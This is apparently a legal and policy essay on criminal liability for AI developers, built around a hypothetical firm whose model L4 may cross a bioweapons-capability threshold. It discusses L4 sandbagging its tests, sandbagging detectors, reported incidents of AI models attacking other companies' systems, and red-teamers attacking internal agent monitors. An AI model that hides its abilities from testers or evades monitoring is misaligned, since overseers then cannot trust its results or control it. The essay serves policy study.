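Almost everything the experts need belongs to Larkfield, including the released weights, the test questions, the scaffolding and the records of who saw which score. A developer that updates its models every few months has little commercial reason to keep the old ones. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun, is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but that law does not cover routine deletion without intent to obstruct. If jurors learn that Larkfield wiped L4 in a panic, they may take it as a sign of guilt, but the deletion would not show what L4 could do.

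A threshold statute would have to say what developers must keep and for how long. It could also require them to send the regulator a hash of the weights on the day of release. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the weights change, so a court could confirm that it had the right model without the regulator holding a copy. For the other material developers must keep, the National Academies caution that the history of an AI system's data is not always as clear or available as lawyers expect with physical evidence.

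Old logs can contain evidence of incidents that nobody noticed at the time. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs and found three intrusions it had missed. But outsiders usually have to ask for such records. Fifteen states demanded them from OpenAI, and Alabama followed with a subpoena.

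Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser, thinks the burden of proof should fall on the company because it has the evidence. He proposes a crime in which prosecutors must prove that a company's AI system caused serious harm, and the company is then guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions. This would not be a threshold offence, but Congress could use part of the idea by making competent testing a defence that Larkfield has to prove. Congress could not make Larkfield prove that L4 was below the threshold as long as being above it remained an element of the crime, because the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove every element.

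### What the experts may tell the jury

Before jurors hear an expert, the judge decides whether the testimony is admissible. Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence* sets out the standard, which is that the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case. The calculation for the 40 tasks would pass easily. A sandbagging detector might not pass if researchers had tested it only on models they had trained to sandbag, because its error rate on a model like L4 would be unknown. According to Kaye and Stern, disputes over statistics are more often about how much weight the evidence deserves than about whether it is admissible. In such a dispute, both sides' experts would testify.

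Kaye and Stern recommend that the parties disclose their data and methods before trial, and in some cases specify the analysis before anyone collects the data. This would suit a threshold case well, because if the two sides agreed on the tools, the number of attempts and the pass mark before the test, neither could choose them afterwards to fit the result. Disclosing the test questions would be a problem, since some might help a person make a weapon. The judge would have to limit who saw them while still letting the defence's experts check them properly.

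AI models now mark many of these tests, and the federal rules do not directly address evidence of this kind. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence, which would matter if a prosecutor offered an AI marker's results without an expert to vouch for them. In June 2026 the judicial committee in charge sent the proposal back for more work, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. In the meantime, a sensible prosecutor would call an expert to vouch for the AI marker's results.

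### The developer that chose not to look

If the offence requires knowledge, prosecutors must prove under *Staples* that the managers knew of L4's ability. Managers might hope to protect themselves by not finding out. The leading case on that tactic is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011).

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the fryer had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying the American market. The Court could think of no motive for hiding the copying from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. It held that a jury could find Pentalpha wilfully blind, which counts as knowledge.

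To be wilfully blind to a fact, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that it exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The U.S. Supreme Court said that indifference to a known risk is not enough.

Larkfield would look very much like Pentalpha if it hired an outside laboratory to test L4 and held back the scaffolding that its own engineers expected to push the score past 60%. A manager who cancelled a planned test after reading those engineers' forecast would also be in trouble. A company that never planned a stronger test is harder to convict, because it has not obviously done anything to avoid the answer. (Some of the appeal rulings that the Court cited treat a deliberate failure to investigate as enough, so it could not feel entirely safe.)

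The belief is harder to prove than the avoidance. The Court did not define a "high probability", but a manager who put the chance that L4 was over the threshold at 30% would probably not meet the standard. Justice Anthony Kennedy pointed out in dissent that someone can believe something is highly probable and still conclude that it isn't true. A manager who had seen only the 54% might claim to have done this. Kennedy also objected that the Court was broadening the meaning of "knowledge", apparently for every federal crime that requires it, in a civil case and without hearing from criminal defence lawyers. The Congressional Research Service also thought, in *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), that the standard might reach all such crimes.

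Recklessness would be much easier to prove, because a 30% chance of a crossing is surely a serious risk when the harm could be an epidemic. Larkfield could reply that the risk was justified, for example because it gave L4 only to a few vetted laboratories. For negligence, the jury would compare Larkfield's testing with what a competent developer would have done, perhaps using the EU's code of practice as a guide.

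### The company in which nobody knew everything

Now suppose three groups at Larkfield each know one relevant fact, but nobody has put the facts together. The biology team knows that L4 scored 54% without aids, the engineers know that their new scaffolding adds about 12 points on tests of this kind, and the lawyers know where the legal line is.

Prosecutors would turn to *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, the bank did not report that a customer, James McDonough, had withdrawn more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and two others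 knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide up their knowledge and should not benefit from doing so.

The ruling is a limited threat to Larkfield because the crime also required wilfulness, which pooled knowledge did not establish. The jury had to find either that some employee had wilfully failed to report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was evidence of both. One teller testified that her head teller had known a withdrawal was reportable and had decided not to report it because McDonough was "a good customer". So at least one person at the bank seems to have known all the relevant facts. Other courts have been more sceptical of collective knowledge. In 2010 the federal appeals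 court in Washington, D.C. rejected it in a civil case about false claims for government money.

Larkfield's position also differs because the facts its employees knew, even when combined, do not establish L4's score. The scaffolding usually adds 12 points, but nobody had tried it on L4's biology test, so 66% was only a forecast. Collective knowledge might make Larkfield aware of a good reason to run the test, but it is a stretch to say that it made the company aware of the result.

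That might be enough for recklessness, if the law lets prosecutors pool awareness of a risk as well as knowledge of a fact. Their case would be stronger with evidence of indifference, such as a warning from the engineers that nobody passed on because the company had no procedure for doing so. The jury in the bank's case could consider how the bank trained its staff and checked their work, and a jury could consider the same things about Larkfield. The First Circuit also allowed jurors to use the bank's sluggish response to the investigation as evidence of its earlier attitude, so a jury might use Larkfield's reaction to the September paper as evidence of its attitude in March. Negligence would be easiest to prove, since a competent developer has someone whose job is to bring such results together.

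Any of these convictions would be against the company. The head tellers were acquitted of helping the bank to break the law, and no individual at Larkfield would be guilty on the basis of knowledge that only the company as a whole had, so no one would face the threat of prison. In England even the company might escape conviction. Slabe explains that English law generally holds a company responsible only if a senior manager committed the offence, whereas American law holds it responsible for offences by any employee acting within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit.

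### The developer whose model hid its ability

In the last case, Larkfield tested L4 with its best scaffolding, and L4 performed below its ability without anyone intending it to. A user later discovered that it could do far more. If the offence requires knowledge, Larkfield should be acquitted, because nobody there knew what L4 could do or avoided finding out.

A prosecutor might argue that L4 itself knew about its ability. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed that courts treat an AI's conduct as that of the company that controls it and benefits from it, much as if it were an employee. Together with the ruling on the bank, this might suggest that Larkfield knew whatever L4 knew. No court has gone that far. As Slabe describes the proposal, courts would infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, and there is no such pattern if L4 has only failed some biology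 questions.

Larkfield's position would be different if the illustrative detector had flagged L4 before release. The flag would mean a 17% chance of sandbagging, which is below the high probability that wilful blindness requires but more than three times the ordinary risk. In the UK auditing game, brief training on one correct answer was enough to expose the sandbagging models. A manager who read the warning, knew of a quick way to check it and released L4 anyway could well be reckless. A manager who ordered the check and saw no improvement probably would not be, even if L4 was sandbagging and the training had failed to expose it.

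Negligence depends on what other developers were doing at the time. If most of them trained their models on a few correct answers before trusting a low score, Larkfield should have done so too, even without a warning. But the methods change quickly and experts disagree about which ones work, so a jury in 2028 might blame Larkfield for missing something few people understood in 2026.

If L4 would have deceived any competent tester, a court could convict Larkfield only under strict liability. Slabe cites two cases, from 1943 and 1975, in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions of company officers who neither committed nor knew of their employees' offences. But he adds that the Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. A 20-year sentence for a manager whom L4 had fooled would be very hard to fit into that category.

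## Rules that rely less on the developer's own result

Larkfield is hard to prosecute largely because the offence requires proof that L4 could help make a weapon. Several proposals would let prosecutors or regulators hold a developer to account without that proof. The table briefly compares them with a threshold offence on four questions: whether the developer still gains by testing weakly, whether anyone can prove a breach, whether a careful developer can know beforehand that it is safe from prosecution, and how a less careful one might get round the rule.

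| Rule | Does weak testing still pay? | Can prosecutors prove a breach? | Does a careful developer know it is safe? | New way of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold offence | Usually | With difficulty near the line | Not near the line | Avoid finding out |
| Duty to test to a stated standard | Not if the penalty is realistic | Yes, from the developer's logs | Yes, if the standard is specific | Do only what the standard lists |
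| Knowingly false reporting | Yes | Yes, if records of the true result survive | Yes | Never obtain the bad result |
| Protection for prompt reporting | Less than before | The developer has to show when it reported | Yes, if the terms are clear | Report every model as insurance |
| Licensed outside auditors | Less, if the developer neither picks nor pays them | Yes for refusing access, less clearly for ignoring advice | Partly | Choose a lenient auditor or hide good tools |
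| Government testers inside companies | Much less | Yes, for release without approval | Yes, after approval | Manage what the testers see |
| Duty to keep weights and logs | Less with weights; logs alone may make it worse | Yes | Yes | Keep sensitive talk off the record |
| Whistleblower protection | Less than before | Often disputed | Mostly | Tell fewer employees |
| Failure to prevent serious harm | Yes, where harm is rare or hard to trace | Harm, yes; its cause, sometimes | Not fully | Build up impressive paperwork |

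### A duty to test properly

A duty to test to a stated standard addresses weak testing most directly, because it makes weak testing itself the offence. In the earlier economic example, the penalty needed to get the developer to test thoroughly could then be smaller than the value of releasing L4. Suppose the standard requires developers to switch off the model's safeguards, use their best scaffolding, allow 100 attempts at each task and train the model on a few correct answers. Larkfield's single unaided run, which produced the 54%, would break at least three of those rules, and its computer logs would record the breaches.

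With a detailed list, a careful developer also knows when it has done enough. But a company can follow the list and do nothing more, and the list will not cover scaffolding developed after it was written. Legislators could add a general duty to use the methods a competent developer would use, much as the EU's code of practice does, although developers would then be less sure whether they were complying. As a compromise, legislators could make it a crime to ignore the list and enforce the general duty only with civil fines. Slabe thinks regulators could use strict liability for simple breaches, such as releasing a model without a required audit.

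People disagree about who should write the standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach under SB 53, which trusts developers to design their own safety practices and gives the state a role in checking their claims. This approach is flexible, and developers have much of the expertise. However, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits.

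Weak testing could also count against a company in a trial over a different matter. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that courts could treat a company as reckless if it had a poor safety culture and no proper process for testing its products, even if no individual there foresaw the harm. It notes that this would require changes to both civil and criminal law.

### Honest reports and early confessions

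An offence of knowingly false reporting is easy to avoid committing and, if the records survive, fairly easy to prove. But developers would still benefit from weak testing, because a company that never gets a score of 66% has no such score to misreport. Legislators could partly address this by making developers report every set-up they tried, with its score, and declare that the list is complete. Larkfield would then commit an offence if it knowingly left out the 66% score, but not if it never tried the better scaffolding.

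A developer that tests well also loses by finding a crossing. Under a ban on possession, Larkfield's report of the 66% would amount to a confession. Suppose the law instead barred prosecution if Larkfield reported the result within ten days, held L4 back and removed the dangerous ability before release. In the economic example, a crossing might then cost Larkfield 30 instead of 100. At a 5% chance of conviction, the penalty needed to make thorough testing worthwhile would fall from 2,000 to 600.

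That is still six times the value of the release. A company that tested weakly would have nothing to report, so such protection works best alongside a duty to test. A nervous company might also report every new model to protect itself, leaving the regulator to work out which ones matter. Delaying the release after each report would make this less tempting. American evidence on pollution audits favours limited immunity over broad immunity, so the protection should end if the developer releases the model unchanged.

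### Who tests from outside today

How far a law can rely on outside testers depends partly on how many there are and what developers let them do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025. Most outside testers had only the access that ordinary customers have. A few, including METR, Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes, tested some models before release, usually by sending questions and reading the answers. They rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Some developers changed a model during testing, which invalidated the earlier results.

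OpenAI and Anthropic had regular arrangements with outside testers. Google DeepMind also used them but disclosed less, while Meta, Mistral and xAI used them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release, and estimated that specialist safety testing employed only a few hundred people full time. Most of the private testing organisations were non-profits, but they depended on developers for access and sometimes for money. A tester that harshly criticised one model might worry about losing access to the next.

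According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), testers with little time can use basic prompts to uncover obvious problems, but they cannot properly elicit a model's abilities. With longer access, they can write new tests for the model and repeat them to reduce the effect of chance. A laboratory with little time might test L4 on the 40 tasks in the earlier example, while one with more time would use 400.

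Outside testers gained better access to AI companies in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases in which testers worked inside a company. In March one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses the company had not known about. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They could not question the model involved, and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised outside reviewers ongoing access, with desks and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised testers access like an employee's.

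An outsider with the same kind of access could read Larkfield's records and discover the 66% figure, though the evaluators did not make those visits to measure help with weapons.

Some outside checks are becoming compulsory. Illinois will require large developers to commission an annual audit of whether they have followed the law, but the auditor need not retest the model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless they cannot find any.

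The White House has relied on promises. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an AI safety accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of January, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and a committee of each company's board should have met to review progress.

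Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its December promise just by signing a contract.

### Auditors and resident inspectors

Licensed verification organisations would take over part of the testing from the developer, but their value depends on who picks and pays them. Under the Illinois law, the company pays the auditor it hires. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, and the factory audits in Gujarat support his concern. Citing the notorious audit failure at the energy company Enron, Brundage and colleagues also warn against auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors could hardly avoid relying on a few clients, since only a handful of companies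 build the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want new ways of paying auditors and a public body that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

It would be easy to prove that Larkfield had refused to hire an auditor or open its records, but it is less clear what should happen after a bad audit. Bullock found that the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would penalise developers for obstructing an audit, but might not require them to act meaningfully on an auditor's recommendations.

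A clean audit should not give a company immunity either. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two unfeasible for now. The best current work reaches only the lowest level, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. If Larkfield showed its auditor the unaided test and kept quiet about the better scaffolding, it might well get a clean report.

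The SAFE AI Act would require government staff to work inside the company, where it would be harder to hide things from them. Other industries already have such inspectors. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and that slaughterhouses may not operate without an inspector present. If government testers ran the biology test themselves, Larkfield would gain much less from running a weak one. If the government then gave its approval, Larkfield would also have a good defence, because American courts are reluctant to convict people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was lawful.

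However, governments struggle to recruit and keep people with the necessary skills, so Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the work to private auditors under public supervision. Companies can also manage what inspectors see. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move awkward discussions to channels inspectors cannot read. Surprise visits would make it harder to stage a good impression. Inspectors who stay for years may grow too close to the company, and some may hope to work there. American banking law addresses this by making certain senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised.

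Voluntary inspection is also weak because a company may invite outsiders mainly when it expects good results, and those outsiders then hold evidence that could be used against it. A federal court, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach that the bank had commissioned from a security consultant. If a threshold offence were in force, Larkfield's lawyers would have good reason to advise against letting METR in. Compulsory inspection would remove that choice, so a company could no longer gain a legal advantage over more open companies by refusing all inspectors.

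### Weights, logs and employees

A duty to keep records does not require anyone to test a model, but it affects what others can prove later. The investigators at OpenAI had transcripts but could not question the model. A court would have the same problem if Larkfield kept L4's logs but deleted its weights.

A duty to keep logs can make thorough testing riskier for the company, because a thorough tester has more to log. A duty to keep weights does not have this effect, because an expert can test L4 later however little testing Larkfield did. Keeping the weights would therefore lower the penalty needed to make thorough testing worthwhile, as an outside test after release would. Larkfield would know exactly what it had to keep, and a court could check the weights against the hash the company had filed. The main drawbacks are storage and the risk that someone steals a copy of a dangerous model.

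Employees can report what the logs don't record. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff who had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would protect employees who report a violation of federal law. Bullock prefers a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, which would also protect people who tell the proper agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety.

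The difference matters to a Larkfield engineer who knows only that the tests were weak. If the law has only a threshold offence, she has no violation to report, so the narrower protection might not cover her. It probably would cover her if weak testing were itself an offence. Larkfield could respond by telling fewer people about each test, but that would also make competent testing harder.

### Guilty unless the company took care

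Slabe's August 2026 proposal drops the capability threshold. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a level set by statute, and that the company had developed the system and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that a manager knew of the danger or that the AI intended anything.

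Slabe adapted the idea from British company law, under which a company commits an offence if it fails to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud by people acting for it. Suppose a salesman at a large firm cheats customers to increase the firm's sales. Under the newest of these offences, created by the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, prosecutors have to show that he committed fraud and meant to benefit the firm, but they do not have to find a guilty director. The court then convicts the firm unless the firm proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud. In Slabe's version, an AI system takes the salesman's place. Fraud requires a dishonest mind, which the law does not recognise in an AI, so he bases the offence on the harm instead of an underlying crime.

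This offence needs no capability threshold because the harm shows what the system could do. If L4 has broken into a hospital's computers, prosecutors do not need results from 40 test tasks and a confidence interval to prove that it can. The trial would mostly be about Larkfield's safeguards. The company would have to prove that it took care, so sparse records would weaken its defence.

Slabe considers two simpler rules. The first would treat the AI as an employee, which would make the quality of the company's precautions irrelevant to its guilt. The second is strict liability, which he rejects for an offence this serious because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. He points out that Congress has already made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme,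 the failure at the centre of TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. A criminal court could also order a company to withdraw a model, or could itself supervise the company's safety programme.

Weak testing would make the defence harder to prove, but that would matter only if L4 did harm that investigators could trace. Suppose one in 20 models released over the threshold does such harm, and courts always convict weak testers and never thorough ones. In the economic example, the penalty would have to exceed 1,750, or 17.5 times the value of the release. If only one in 100 did, the penalty would have to exceed 8,750. The offence therefore suits hacking, where AI systems have already caused several incidents, better than biology, where the first incident might be a catastrophe.

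Cause would be harder to prove in biology too. An attacker who used L4 might also have used textbooks and another company's model, and prosecutors would have to show that L4 had materially contributed. A careful developer could not be certain which precautions a jury would find reasonable. The British government has published guidance on preventing fraud, and an American agency could do the same for AI. A cynical company might follow such guidance on paper only. It might also put development and deployment into separate firms, because the offence applies to a company that did both. The statute could prevent this by covering related companies.

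The main objection is that nobody can bring this charge until the harm has happened, and after an epidemic a conviction would do little for the victims. Slabe expects few convictions and says the purpose is to change how companies behave beforehand. He also asks how many near misses the public will tolerate, but a near miss might not cause enough harm to fall under the statute. Another objection is that his offence applies to companies, so on its own it would not threaten managers with prison, and that threat was the best economic reason for using criminal law.

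### Why keep a threshold offence?

Suppose Larkfield follows every rule about procedure. It tests L4 thoroughly, finds that the model gets 90% of the biology questions right, reports the score truthfully, opens its records to an auditor and keeps the weights. Then it releases the model. It has broken no duty to test or report truthfully, and Slabe's offence does not apply until somebody gets hurt. A threshold offence would forbid the release itself, before any harm.

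A regulator could also issue an order forbidding it, which would be easier to enforce in court. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5. Bullock explains that, in practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. So an agency can act fast without a threshold offence, although Bullock criticises the government for improvising with powers not designed for AI and for giving the company no due process.

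But an order depends on officials noticing the danger in time and being willing to act, while a statutory ban applies even if they don't. Federal prosecutors also answer to the government of the day, but they generally have five years to bring charges, so a company could not rely on a friendly administration to protect it permanently.

A ban also makes clear which conduct is wrong. If a court convicts Larkfield over a missing log, the public learns only that the company kept careless records. Supporters of a threshold offence can make Slabe's argument that the purpose of criminal law is to mark conduct as wrongful. In their view, releasing a model that can help an amateur start an epidemic is wrong even if no one has used it that way yet. A director who opposes the release would find it easier to tell colleagues that it is a crime than to debate how cautious the company should be.

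In March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, even before any harm occurs, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). A saved conversation could prove what a chatbot has produced, whereas proving the most it could do takes a long series of tests. This advantage is smaller for weapons instructions, because an expert would still have to judge whether they would work.

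Supporters could make a threshold offence easier to prove in a similar way, by limiting it to companies that release a model after it has scored above the threshold on a specified test. Prosecutors would then need the test report and evidence that the managers had seen it. This version would cover the release at 90%, and would not punish a developer whose model later turned out to be more capable than anyone knew. It would also give Larkfield more reason to avoid learning what its model can do, so it would work only if another rule ensured that somebody ran the test properly.
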